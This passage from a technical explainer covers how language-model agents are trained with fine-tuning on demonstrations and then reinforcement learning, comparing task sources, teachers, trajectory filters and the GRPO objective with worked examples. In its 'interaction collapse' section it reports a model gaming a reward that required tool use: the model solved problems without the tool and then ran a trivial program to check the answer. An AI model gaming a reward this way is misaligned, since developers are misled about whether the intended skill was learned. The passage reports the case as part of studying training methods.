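| TMax-13K | 49% | 0.997 | 65.6 | 29.6 |
| Endless Terminals | 92% | 0.481 | 62.0 | 28.4 |
| CLI-Gym | 41% | 0.283 | 61.6 | 24.6 |
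| SWE-Smith | 54% | 0.146 | 60.2 | 27.3 |
| TermiGen | 57% | 0.646 | 54.7 | 21.2 |
| TerminalTraj | 54% | 0.363 | 52.5 | 15.9 |

The choice of tasks matters. TerminalTraj raised the Terminal-Bench Lite score by only three points and lowered the other score below its starting value of 20.5. But neither difficulty nor balance explains the ranking. TermiGen came fifth despite having the second-best balance. Endless Terminals came second even though it is by far the easiest set for Gemini. A set that is easy for a strong model may still be hard enough for a 9B one.

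TMax-13K's lead may come more from the repairs than from the sampling. Its unrepaired version scored 59.8 and 27.3, about the same as SWE-Smith. The other sets did not get the same audit, which might have improved them too. Ivison and colleagues took the idea from River, a project that found that repairing and filtering existing task sets could improve results.

### Tasks that a model writes for itself

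A developer might not have access to a model as strong as Gemini 3 Pro, or might not be allowed to train on its output. Ivison and colleagues therefore ran the whole pipeline again, using Qwen 3.5 9B to write, audit and repair the tasks. RL on the resulting set of about 3,100 tasks raised the same model's score from 49.4 to 62.0 on Terminal-Bench Lite and from 20.5 to 27.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Both final scores are lower than those from the full set, but the differences are within the margin of error, and the self-written set has less than a quarter as many tasks.

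A model can learn from problems it set itself. Ivison and colleagues suggest that making a task can be easier than solving it because the writer has information that the solver lacks. In their example, the writer of a sudoku can start from a completed grid and erase numbers, while the solver has to work out what they were.

For some of TMax's fixtures, the writer also chooses the answer first. In one kind, the writer plants a fault in a working software package, and the agent has to find it. In another, the writer compiles a program and strips out the labels that would help someone read it, and the agent has to work out what the program does. The verifier can therefore score attempts correctly even if the writer could not have solved the task from the agent's position.

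This advantage disappears when the writer doesn't know the answer either, as with an unexplained fault in someone else's software. Knowing the answer also doesn't guarantee a good verifier, and a 9B auditor probably misses faults that GPT 5.6 Sol would catch. People supplied the nine axes and the pipeline, so the model did not improve entirely on its own. Ivison and colleagues say it is unclear whether stronger or weaker models would get similar results. They expect the pipeline to struggle with tasks that involve large codebases, which are hard to generate.

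### Short programming problems came first among eight sources

Raoof and colleagues did eight RL runs from the same SFT checkpoint of Qwen3-8B, changing only the source of the tasks. The table gives each run's average score over SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench Lite and Terminal-Bench 2.0. The checkpoint averaged 15.1 before RL.

| Task source | What the agent has to do | Average after RL |
|---|---|---|
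| pymethods2test | Write one Python function | 21.7 |
| R2E-Gym | Fix a fault in a code repository | 17.4 |
| nemotron-code-oracle | Solve a filtered mix of coding problems | 16.2 |
| inferredbugs | Fix a bug in a real repository | 15.6 |
| llm-verifier-freelancer | Do a freelance job, verified by a language model | 15.3 |
| SWE-Smith | Fix a fault in a code repository | 15.1 |
| code-contests | Solve a competitive-programming problem | 15.1 |
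| nl2bash | Turn a plain request into a shell command | 14.1 |

The best-performing task set looks the least like agent work. Its tasks are programming contest problems rewritten as single functions with automatically generated tests. Descriptions are about 200 words long and solutions about 20 lines, and the agent never has to navigate a repository. Training on these tasks still produced the 12-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of repository work.

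One explanation Raoof and colleagues give is that the tasks don't depend on old GitHub links that may have broken and all run in the same software environment, so fewer attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. The problems are also moderately hard. The average reward stayed near 0.5 for most of the run, which left room to improve and, in their view, rewarded the model for working more thoroughly. The code-contests tasks also came from programming competitions, but their average reward rose only from 0.06 to 0.14, so the subject matter alone can't explain the result.

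Reward gains during training were a poor predictor of final scores. Reward rose from 0.54 to 0.73 on the freelance jobs and from 0.21 to 0.46 on inferredbugs, but neither source raised the benchmark average by more than half a point. On the source with the best final scores, reward barely rose before the saved checkpoint. A developer comparing task sources therefore has to test the resulting models on separate tasks.

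The paper is less consistent about what the model learned. Its main text describes a change from repetitive exploring to a compact routine of exploring, patching and submitting. The measurements in its appendix, which are better evidence, show the trained model exploring more, with tool calls on SWE-bench Verified rising from 31 to 41 per attempt.

A good source of tasks for RL can be a poor one for SFT. Raoof and colleagues ranked 95 task sources by how well they worked for SFT, and SWE-Smith came first while pymethods2test came 85th. An SFT demonstration has to show the behaviour the model should copy, and a one-function problem gives little opportunity to show it. RL only needs tasks whose scores separate better attempts from worse ones.

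SWE-Smith's result may also have been weak because the starting checkpoint had already learned from demonstrations on SWE-Smith tasks, so further training on them added little. In the TMax experiments, RL on SWE-Smith raised Qwen 3.5 9B's score on Terminal-Bench Lite by almost 11 points. That run was longer and used a stronger model, so the ranking of task sources probably differs between projects.

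### Replacing the live web with a local copy

Training deep research agents, which answer a question through repeated searching and reading, is difficult because the web, unlike a code repository, doesn't fit in a container. According to the Allen Institute for AI's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (December 2026), one attempt often involves more than 100 searches, and one training run can generate about 10 million. Commercial search services charge for each query and limit the rate, so beyond a certain point adding GPUs doesn't make training faster.

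*DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria and colleagues, 2026) moved the searching to a local collection of documents. Its framework, DR-Anything, starts from a document collection and as few as 100 seeds, such as names or user queries. An existing research agent explores the collection from each seed, gathers facts, and writes a question and its verifier. As with the sudoku, the agent sees the evidence before it writes the question. The framework then predicts what a trained agent will search for, fetches matching pages from the web once, and adds them to the collection. During RL, a local search program answers every search query.

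Search fees came to $17.52, compared with $4,548 on the live web, and the average wait for searches in one attempt fell from 186 seconds to 0.8 seconds. These figures cover only searching and exclude GPU costs.

Chen, Faria and colleagues tested the trained models on the live web to check whether the agent had only learned to search the local copy. The model scored 27.5% before training, 35.4% after training on the live web and 38.2% after training in simulation. They describe this as showing no gap between simulation and reality, whereas earlier projects with local search had often found one.

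The added pages seem to be part of the reason, because training on the same questions gave better results with the expanded collection than with a fixed one such as Wikipedia. A local copy has to contain the pages the agent will look for, including ones that turn out not to help. But the agent searched more persistently and scored higher on the live web when it was trained with a weaker search program than with a stronger one.

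The resulting model, DR-Tulu2-4B, started from Qwen 3.5 4B and went through RL without any further SFT. It averaged 49.3 across ten research benchmarks, compared with 39.6 for the strongest earlier open research agent. Ai2 also says the local environment made long attempts practical. The model trained with up to 150 tool calls per attempt, while some earlier open agents had as few as 10.

### When no program can check the answer

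A test can confirm that a log filter works, but not that a legal memo is sound. For work of this kind, developers write a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and have a language model judge each answer against it. If $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 when it does not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion, a simple way to combine the judgments is

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

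An answer that meets criteria with weights of 3 and 2 but misses one with a weight of 1 scores 5/6, or about 0.83. Partial credit lets RL learn from incomplete answers, but the score is less reliable because a judge can grade the same file differently on repeated checks, whereas a program usually gives the same result. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so an inconsistent judge can give the worse of two similar answers the higher score.

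Where written criteria replace tests, accurate scoring depends largely on how each criterion is worded. The company Paper Instruments gives an example in *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), its account of training the open-weight GLM-5.3 Flash with RL on tasks from finance, law, consulting and operations. In one task, the agent has to tell a company's board which decisions it can approve now and which still need a lawyer's clearance. A criterion that requires the exact phrase "sole forecast basis" rejects good answers that use other words. One that requires only a "useful forecast update" accepts answers that don't mention the lawyer's clearance. A sound criterion names both groups of decisions and requires the answer to separate them, in any wording.

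Paper Instruments therefore has each criterion test one claim and include the facts and dates that the judge needs. It generated all its tasks synthetically and decided against using real users' requests, because users leave too much unsaid. Someone who asks about the "top 10" medical technology companies may mean the top 10 by revenue, and a rubric based on revenue would penalize an answer that ranked them by market value.

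The trained model outscored GLM-5.3 Flash on all six professional-work benchmarks the company used, by an average of 4.1 points. This shows that RL can work with judged scores, but the figure covers the whole training run, so it can't show how much the careful wording contributed.

A fixed rubric can also become less useful as the model improves, because a criterion that every attempt meets no longer separates good attempts from bad ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research* addresses this by revising the rubrics during training, based on what the agent's searches find and how its answers differ. The method produced DR Tulu-8B, the predecessor of DR Tulu 2. The 8B model's average benchmark score rose from 56.0 after SFT to 63.7 after RL, according to Ai2's *DR Tulu 8B*.

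Rubrics may not have to evolve in this way. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes another 8B research agent, also trained from a model in the Qwen3-8B family with a similar RL method. Its training data came from the local collections of Wikipedia articles and scientific papers that the agent searched. The agent achieved a higher average score than DR Tulu-8B, although DR Tulu-8B did better on rubric coverage and citation recall in one comparison. The two projects used different questions and search tools, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the rubrics.

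## The first stage: fine-tuning on demonstrations

Once the tasks exist, a developer can produce demonstrations for SFT. A teacher, usually a stronger model, attempts each task while the harness records what the teacher writes and what the tools return. The developer keeps some of these trajectories and trains the starting model on them with the masked loss described earlier. Training usually takes several passes over the data, called epochs, with checkpoints saved along the way. The developer then starts RL from one of these checkpoints.

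The most systematic evidence about these choices comes from the OpenThoughts-Agent project, where Raoof and colleagues changed one step at a time. For each option they collected 10,000 trajectories, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them for seven epochs, and tested the resulting model three times on each of three benchmarks. Because they tested straight after SFT, the results show which data produce the best SFT model, but the best data for preparing a model for RL may be different.

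### Choosing tasks to demonstrate

The source of the tasks mattered more than any other choice. The table shows the top four and the last of the 95 sources that Raoof and colleagues ranked. Scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Task source | What the tasks are | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Smith | Faults in code repositories | 32.3 | 17.6 | 6.4 |
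| SuperUser | Questions people posted about using computers | 13.3 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| Tezos | Questions people posted about a blockchain | 16.3 | 16.9 | 9.4 |
| IssueTasks | Synthetic software issues | 24.0 | 16.4 | 6.7 |
| AgentTuning-OS | Operating-system tasks from an earlier agent dataset | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.4 |

The best source scored more than 30 points above the worst on SWE-bench Verified and about 10 points above it on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Among the good sources, repository faults helped most with repository work, and ordinary computer questions helped most with command-line work.

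Mixing sources gave more balanced results. With 2,500 trajectories from each of the top four sources, the model averaged 18.2 over the three benchmarks, compared with 16.7 for SWE-Smith alone. That difference is smaller than the gap between SWE-Smith's own two results, since it averaged 18.8 in the earlier comparison of sources, apparently with the same recipe. The improvement on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is more convincing, because the mix scored 8.2 and SWE-Smith alone scored 6.4 in one comparison and 4.5 in the other. Spreading the 10,000 trajectories over 32 sources lowered the average over the three benchmarks to 15.0.

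Raoof and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the tasks to make them harder or add constraints, but no rewriting method reliably beat using the original tasks. Selecting tasks worked better. Training on the tasks that drew the longest responses from GPT-5 gave an average of 17.4, against 14.1 for a random selection. The researchers treat response length as a sign of difficulty, but the tasks with the shortest responses also beat the random selection, with an average of 16.0, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

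### The strongest model was the weakest teacher

Raoof and colleagues next gave the same mix of tasks to five teachers and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each teacher's trajectories.

| Teacher | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3 | 14.2 | 8.2 | 18.6 |
| GLM-5 | 33.0 | 14.3 | 7.5 | 18.3 |
| GLM-4.7 (compressed) | 28.0 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 18.2 |
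| GLM-4.6 (compressed) | 26.0 | 17.0 | 6.4 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7 | 10.4 | 3.8 | 11.9 |

GPT-5.3-Codex performed best of the five teachers on the benchmarks, but the student trained on its demonstrations came last on all three. The top three teachers are too close to separate, but Raoof and colleagues chose GLM-4.7 because it ranked first when they weighted the benchmarks equally.

The experiment doesn't show why GPT-5.3-Codex was such a poor teacher. The student may have seen commands without the reasoning behind them, because OpenAI does not normally release its models' full reasoning. It may also have had little searching, checking or repair to imitate, because a very capable teacher solves tasks in few steps. *ASTER*, whose experiments appear below, attributes demonstrations with few tool calls to efficient teachers. Whatever the cause, a developer should judge a teacher by fine-tuning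 on a sample of its trajectories, because the teacher's own benchmark scores can be misleading.

### Keeping the longer attempts

Raoof and colleagues tested three simple rules for discarding trajectories. Dropping those with fewer than five turns gave an average of 19.9. Dropping those that ran out of time gave 18.4, and dropping those in which the teacher delegated work to a second agent gave 17.1.

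Longer trajectories contain more tokens, but the five-turn rule helped even when the amount of training data was held constant. Raoof and colleagues compared two training sets of about 145 million tokens each, one with 9,859 trajectories of at least five turns and the other with 14,470 drawn at random. The model trained on the longer trajectories averaged 18.0, against 14.5 for the other. It scored 5.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 3.8 higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while the difference on Terminal-Bench Lite was within the noise.

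A likely reason is that a trajectory of one or two turns can show little of how the agent reads a result and changes its approach. None of the three rules depends on whether the attempt succeeded, so the comparison does not show whether developers should also discard failed attempts.

Adding more attempts at the same tasks eventually stopped improving scores. When Raoof and colleagues increased the dataset from 31,600 to 100,000 trajectories this way, the score rose by three points on SWE-bench Verified and fell by two on Terminal-Bench 2.0, both within the margin of error. One source of tasks, Tezos, had only 997 distinct tasks. Scores started rising again after a language model reworded those into more than 21,000 versions, even though the underlying problems were the same.

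Rewriting had no clear benefit at 10,000 trajectories, so it may help mainly when training would otherwise repeat the same instructions many times. Raoof and colleagues also changed how often they sampled each task, which could explain some of the improvement.

### Real attempts compared with edited ones

Some developers make tool-use demonstrations from solutions written without tools, by replacing certain steps with tool calls and inserting the results. For example, an editor could take a solution that adds up a long series by hand and replace the addition with a short program and its output. These "stitched" trajectories are easy to make, but the original writer never decided to use a tool, so the surrounding text may not explain why the call comes at that point or what to do if it fails.

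Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, compared a stitched dataset from the earlier ReTool project with real attempts by a teacher model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, at about 6,000 problems using a code interpreter. They used another model to score many of the attempts and kept about 3,000 in total. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on each dataset and ran each resulting model 32 times on every AIME 2025 problem.

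| Training data | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 32 attempts | Correct by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stitched trajectories | 3.65% | 22.22% | 0.10% |
| Real trajectories | 29.79% | 72.88% | 45.82% |

Before this training, the same model scored 16.3% with tools and 47.4% without them. Training on stitched trajectories therefore lowered its score with tools, while training on real ones nearly doubled it, though the model still did better without tools. Real trajectories also worked better for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 18.2% after training on them and 5.2% after training on stitched ones.

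Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to behaviour that stitching leaves out. In their real trajectories, the teacher works out which part of a problem suits a tool, checks intermediate results, and changes strategy after a failed attempt. But the datasets also differ in their problems, teachers and filtering, so stitching may not explain the entire 26-point gap.

Stitched data can still lead to a capable agent after RL. ReTool's own 32B model, which went through both stages, reached 49.3% on AIME 2025. To compare how well the two kinds of demonstration prepare a model for RL, a developer has to run RL after fine-tuning on each.

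### Interaction collapse

*ASTER* did this in a comparison of five ways to start RL. All five began with Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which its maker had already trained to reason at length. In each run, the model learned to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter.

| Start | Preparation before RL | What happened during RL |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | None | Tool use moved towards a minimum. |
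| ZeroForceTool | None, but a correct answer earned a reward only if the model had used a tool | Tool use rose, then often shrank to shallow checks. |
| ReTool | SFT on stitched trajectories, mostly with one or two tool calls | Tool use rose, then fell, and accuracy soon levelled off. |
| DemyAgent | SFT on Yu and colleagues' real trajectories, also mostly with one or two calls | Tool use settled at about four calls per attempt. |
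| ASTER | SFT on 45,000 real trajectories, including many more with long series of calls | Tool use stayed high, and accuracy was the best of the five. |

Interaction collapse is clearest in the second row. The reward required a tool call, but the model could satisfy it by solving the problem without the tool and then running a trivial program to confirm the answer. The requirement therefore did not make the model use the tool to solve the problem.

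The ReTool and DemyAgent cold starts did no better than direct RL. Real trajectories were therefore not enough when most contained only one or two tool calls.

The starting model probably contributed to the collapse, since it already scored 72.7% on AIME 2025 without tools and had little need for them. When Yu and colleagues applied RL directly to this model, its tool calls also fell to almost zero. After SFT on their real trajectories, it used tools actively but ended up only about as accurate as a model without the habit of long reasoning. They suggest the model had to unlearn some of its internal reasoning while it learned to use tools, which cancelled out its early lead.

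The five-way comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of tool calls. The ASTER dataset had 45,000 trajectories, compared with about 3,000 in Yu and colleagues' set, and came from a different teacher, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. The team checked, though, that the problems in the ASTER and ReTool datasets were similarly difficult for the starting model.

### Fewer demonstrations with more tool calls

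A second experiment controls for most of these differences. *ASTER* split its own dataset by the number of tool calls in each trajectory, fine-tuned the model on each subset, and then ran the same RL on each resulting model.

| Demonstrations | Number of trajectories | Rank on AIME 2025 after RL |
|---|---|---|
| At least 9 tool calls | 4,000 | 1 |
| Full dataset | 45,000 | 2 |
| At most 5 tool calls | 37,000 | 3 |
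| At most 1 tool call | 22,000 | 4 |

The smallest subset gave the best result. The share of trajectories with many tool calls fits all four results. Less SFT could itself have helped the smallest subset, since at the team's standard settings 4,000 trajectories amount to about 190 updates to the model, compared with about 2,100 for the full dataset. But among the other three results, more SFT went with a better rank.

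The model trained on the 4,000 trajectories also kept higher entropy throughout RL, meaning its choices stayed more varied. This gave RL more chances to find a useful sequence of tool calls.

The team used this subset for its final models. The table shows their accuracy at each stage on AIME 2025 and on HMMT 2025, a harder school mathematics contest.

| Model | Contest | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
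|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | AIME 2025 | 72.7 | 54.6 | 85.0 |
| 4B | HMMT 2025 | 48.1 | 43.3 | 73.3 |
| 1.7B | AIME 2025 | 38.3 | 19.0 | 59.6 |
| 1.7B | HMMT 2025 | 25.8 | 11.3 | 47.5 |

On AIME 2025, the 4B model's score fell 18 points during SFT and then rose 30 during RL. The model's score before training came from reasoning without tools, so SFT replaced a method the model had mastered with one it was still learning. A developer who looked only at accuracy after SFT would have concluded that the first stage had failed.

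### Matching the tool-call limit to later use

The harness also limits how many tool calls the model may make in one attempt. *ASTER* ran RL twice from the same SFT checkpoint, once with a limit of 10 calls and once with a limit of 50, then tested both models with limits from 2 to 256.

| Limit during RL | Accuracy with 2 calls allowed | Accuracy with 256 calls allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 calls | 51.5% | 77.7% |
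| 50 calls | 32.3% | 83.0% |

The model trained with the higher limit made better use of a large number of calls but did much worse when it could make only two, presumably because it had learned to spread its work over many calls and could not finish in two. Developers who expect users to set a tight limit on cost or time should therefore train with a similar limit.

### Changing what the model inherits from its teacher

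Tool-use habits from SFT often persist through RL. In the *ASTER* experiment with subsets, each model's number of tool calls during RL stayed close to the pattern in its demonstrations. Demonstrations in which the teacher gives up early can therefore still limit the agent during RL.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SynPlanResearch-R1*, tackled this problem in agents that answer questions by searching the web. Their teacher, Qwen3-32B, made only 1.40 tool calls per question on average and almost never opened a page that its searches had found. So they gave the teacher a random plan for each attempt. Each plan had three to eight steps and began with a search. Every later step was equally likely to be another search or opening a page.

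When given only the plan, the teacher followed it in 28% of attempts. Zeng and colleagues therefore also wrote the start of each of the teacher's thoughts, using a cue such as a suggestion to examine one of the pages. The teacher completed the thought and chose its action.

| Instructions to the teacher | Searches | Pages opened | Total calls | Attempts that followed the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
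| Standard | 1.35 | 0.05 | 1.40 | |
| With a random plan | 1.48 | 0.57 | 2.05 | 28% |
| With a random plan and cues | 2.72 | 1.64 | 4.36 | 77% |

They made 16 attempts per question and kept those with a correct answer and a valid format. Another model then rewrote the thoughts to make the cues sound natural, but skipping this step barely changed the final results.

After the same RL, the model that learned from these trajectories made more tool calls and scored higher than one with an ordinary cold start. Leaving out the cues lowered the final score on WebWalkerQA, a test of finding information across linked web pages, from 0.474 to 0.411. Scores on two other groups of questions also fell, but the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 0.475 to 0.511. More searching may help less when a question depends mainly on reasoning.

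Although the random plans were not good research strategies, they helped by making the model familiar with a wider range of actions. RL could then reinforce the actions that led to correct answers.

Yu and colleagues found that their strongest models made fewer tool calls and reasoned more before each one, with over 70% of the calls succeeding, so more calls are not always better by the end of training. This is compatible with the ASTER results, where the number of calls also fell during the first part of RL, then rose again when the team allowed longer attempts. RL seems to be better at removing unnecessary calls than at introducing long sequences of calls that the model has rarely tried.

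Filtering also affects what the model learns from the demonstrations. ASTER kept only trajectories in which the final answer was correct and every tool call ran without an error. This removes bad code, but the demonstrations then never show how to respond when a program crashes. The model must already have that skill from earlier training or learn it during RL. To teach it through SFT, a developer has to keep some trajectories in which the teacher makes such an error and fixes it.

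### Teaching the format without the reasoning

SFT can also leave problem-solving almost entirely to RL. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *rStar2-Agent*, trained the base model Qwen3-14B-Base to solve mathematics problems with Python. Their SFT data contained no long reasoning. It had about 165,000 examples of tool calls and code, 30,000 of following instructions, and 27,000 of ordinary conversation. The total, about 222,000, is far more than ASTER used, but the examples taught the model little about reasoning.

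After SFT, the model called tools about as well as Alibaba's post-trained version of Qwen3-14B on a standard test, but it scored 3.3% on AIME 2024 and 0% on AIME 2025. After 510 steps of RL, it scored 80.6% and 69.8%.

AIME is much harder than many other mathematics problems. After SFT, the model scored zero on it but still solved 57.4% of MATH-500, an easier set. It could therefore probably solve some of the 42,000 RL training problems from the beginning, which would give RL some correct solutions to reinforce.

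Shang and colleagues left out reasoning to avoid overfitting to the demonstrations and to keep the model's early responses short. Responses averaged about 1,000 tokens at the start of RL, so the first attempts took little compute to generate. The whole RL stage took a week on 64 GPUs.

Shang and colleagues also compared their method with ReTool's on Qwen2.5-32B. Their model reached 57.3% on AIME 2025, against 49.3% for ReTool, which had used SFT with reasoning. This is weak evidence about SFT, because they applied no further SFT to the 32B model, used a different RL method, and trained for 700 steps instead of 400.

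The success of rStar2-Agent seems to conflict with ASTER's finding that a model needs demonstrations with many tool calls. The starting models may explain the difference. ASTER began with a model that already solved hard problems by reasoning at length, so it had an effective alternative to using tools. The model in rStar2-Agent did not reason at length after SFT, and it developed its reasoning and its use of Python together during RL. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment covered here tests both kinds of SFT on both kinds of model.

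### How much SFT is too much

SFT can continue to raise a model's score after it has stopped helping the RL that follows. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang et al., 2025) reports that, in mathematical reasoning, training on fewer examples for more epochs produced higher scores after SFT than training once on more varied examples. But high scores after SFT did not reliably predict the gains from RL, and models that scored higher after SFT could score lower after RL.

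*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) tests more directly how the amount of SFT affects later RL. The researchers fine-tuned a base model on a general instruction dataset, saved checkpoints along the way, and ran identical RL from each. The more SFT steps a checkpoint had, the worse it did after RL. Even ten steps, out of about 800 in a full pass over the data, had some negative effects.

SFT had little to add in that experiment because the tasks involved no tools and the base model could already attempt the problems in plain text. An agent that can't yet produce a valid tool call has more to learn from SFT. For Qwen3-8B, as described earlier, RL achieved little without SFT and much more after it. The harm that *SimpleRL-Zoo* found is therefore a reason to stop SFT early, but it doesn't show that agents should skip it.

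Zeng and colleagues trained for two and a half epochs, Shang and colleagues for three, Yu and colleagues for five, the ASTER team for six, and Raoof and colleagues for seven. None reports a comparison that changes only the number of epochs and then runs RL, so these studies don't establish a correct number.

### Choosing the checkpoint for RL

Accuracy after SFT is a poor guide for choosing between checkpoints, so a developer needs other measures, such as pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Yu and colleagues argue that much of what RL does is turn occasional successes into regular ones, so a large gap between pass@k and average accuracy leaves room for improvement. After SFT on real trajectories, their 4B model solved 29.8% of AIME 2025 problems on an average attempt and 72.9% at least once in 32 attempts. After RL, its average accuracy was 70.0%.

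This makes pass@k a useful clue, though it isn't a strict upper limit, because RL also raised pass@k in the experiments. A high pass@k can also be misleading, because a reasoning model that ignores its tools might solve many problems in 32 attempts and still undergo interaction collapse later.

A sensible procedure is to save several checkpoints during SFT and put each through the sampling run described earlier. Among those that pass the run's checks on format and tool use, the best candidates have a high pass@k and varied attempts, even if a later checkpoint has higher average accuracy.

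A developer can then choose between two or three candidates by doing a short RL run from each, as long as the runs aren't too short. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, the model trained with random plans earned less reward early in RL than the model with the ordinary cold start, and overtook it only later. A developer who stopped both runs early would have kept the weaker model.

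## The second stage: reinforcement learning on whole attempts

With a checkpoint from SFT and a set of scored tasks, a developer can start RL. Training repeats the same step, often hundreds of times:

1. The training program draws a batch of tasks.
2. The model attempts each task several times in the harness. Sixteen tasks with eight attempts each, for example, give 128 trajectories.
3. The verifier scores every attempt, and the program adds any penalties or bonuses.
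4. The program compares the scores within each group of attempts and computes the advantages.
5. An optimizer adjusts the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the better attempts, and less likely to write what it wrote in the worse ones.

The updated model then makes the next batch of attempts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, tested how much this matters by fine-tuning a 1.3B model on correct answers to mathematics problems, sampled either from the starting model or from the current one. The two sources worked about equally well early in training, but answers from the current model were clearly better later, once it had moved away from its starting point. GRPO, which also makes the worse answers less likely, outperformed both.

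### The GRPO objective

For each task, GRPO maximizes the quantity below. This version includes the mask for tool outputs that *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used when training models to answer questions with a search engine.

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{\sum_t m_{i,t}}\sum_{t} m_{i,t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

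| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $G$ | The number of attempts in the group |
| $m_{i,t}$ | 1 if the model wrote token *t* of attempt *i*, and 0 if a tool returned it |
| $\rho_{i,t}=\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}$ | The token's probability under the current model, divided by its probability under the model that made the attempt |
| $\hat A_i=\dfrac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$ | The attempt's advantage: its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation |
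| clip | Holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ and $1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}$. The original method uses the same value, often 0.2, on both sides. |
| $\beta D_{i,t}$ | The KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model, usually the checkpoint where RL began |

Clipping limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model. Suppose the model gave a 10% probability to a token in a successful attempt. With a clip value of 0.2, training raises that probability until it reaches 12%, and then the token stops contributing to the update. If the attempt had failed, training would lower the probability only until it reached 8%. The formula takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped values so that training can still correct a probability that has moved the wrong way. If the probability of the token from the successful attempt has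 fallen to 7%, the unclipped value is smaller, so training raises it.

The ratio starts at 1 and changes only if the program makes several updates from the same batch of attempts. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect there. But generating long attempts is slow, so many agent projects collect a large batch and split it into several updates. The later updates then use attempts from a slightly older version of the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *ARLArena* on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text. Collecting four times as many groups per batch, while keeping each update the same size, lowered the success rate from 60.8% to 52.7%.

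### Eight attempts with two successes

Suppose a model attempts a task eight times and succeeds twice. The scores are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
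|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success on a hard task therefore counts for much more than a routine success on an easy one. A rare failure also counts for much more than a routine one. If a sandbox crashes during one attempt at an easy task, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, even though the agent's work may have been sound. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) points out that GRPO assumes the attempts in a group ran under comparable conditions, and that this assumption often fails in long agent tasks.

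### Good steps in failed attempts

GRPO gives every token the model wrote in an attempt the same advantage. In the earlier `orders.csv` example, the model loaded the file with the wrong separator and then diagnosed the mistake. Suppose one of the six failed attempts includes this correct diagnosis but then writes the answer to the wrong file. Every token of the diagnosis gets −0.58, the same as the final mistake. In a successful attempt that begins with the faulty script, the script gets +1.73, the same as the repair. *TRIAGE* (2026) identifies penalizing useful steps in failed attempts and rewarding harmful steps in successful ones as the basic weakness of scoring only outcomes.

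Training can still work because the errors partly cancel across the group. If the correct diagnosis appears in both successes and in three of the failures, the total push on it, ignoring differences in length, is 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 = +1.73, so the model becomes more likely to make that diagnosis. In general, the push on a step is positive when attempts that contain it succeed more often than the group as a whole. But the errors can cancel only if the same step appears in several attempts, and long attempts soon diverge. A good decision that appears in just one attempt is penalized if that attempt fails.

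Several methods try to give individual steps more accurate credit. GiGPO looks for situations that several attempts share, such as standing in the same room with the same objects, and compares the actions the model took there. When Wang and colleagues added this comparison to GRPO, success on ALFWorld rose from 62.4% to 81.1%, but it fell by about a point on a simulated shopping site and on a box-pushing puzzle. GiGPO still relies on final outcomes, and *My FAULT* (2026) notes that it penalizes a failed attempt at every situation that a successful attempt also reached. *My FAULT* instead penalizes only the steps cited in a verified diagnosis of the failure. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) maps how actions lead from one situation to another and credits a step by how close it brings the agent to the goal. *DRACO* (2026) has a grader mark steps against a rubric and uses the marks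 to adjust each step's advantage. The next section covers trained critics and rewards for partial progress, which address the same problem.

### Why the mask matters more in RL

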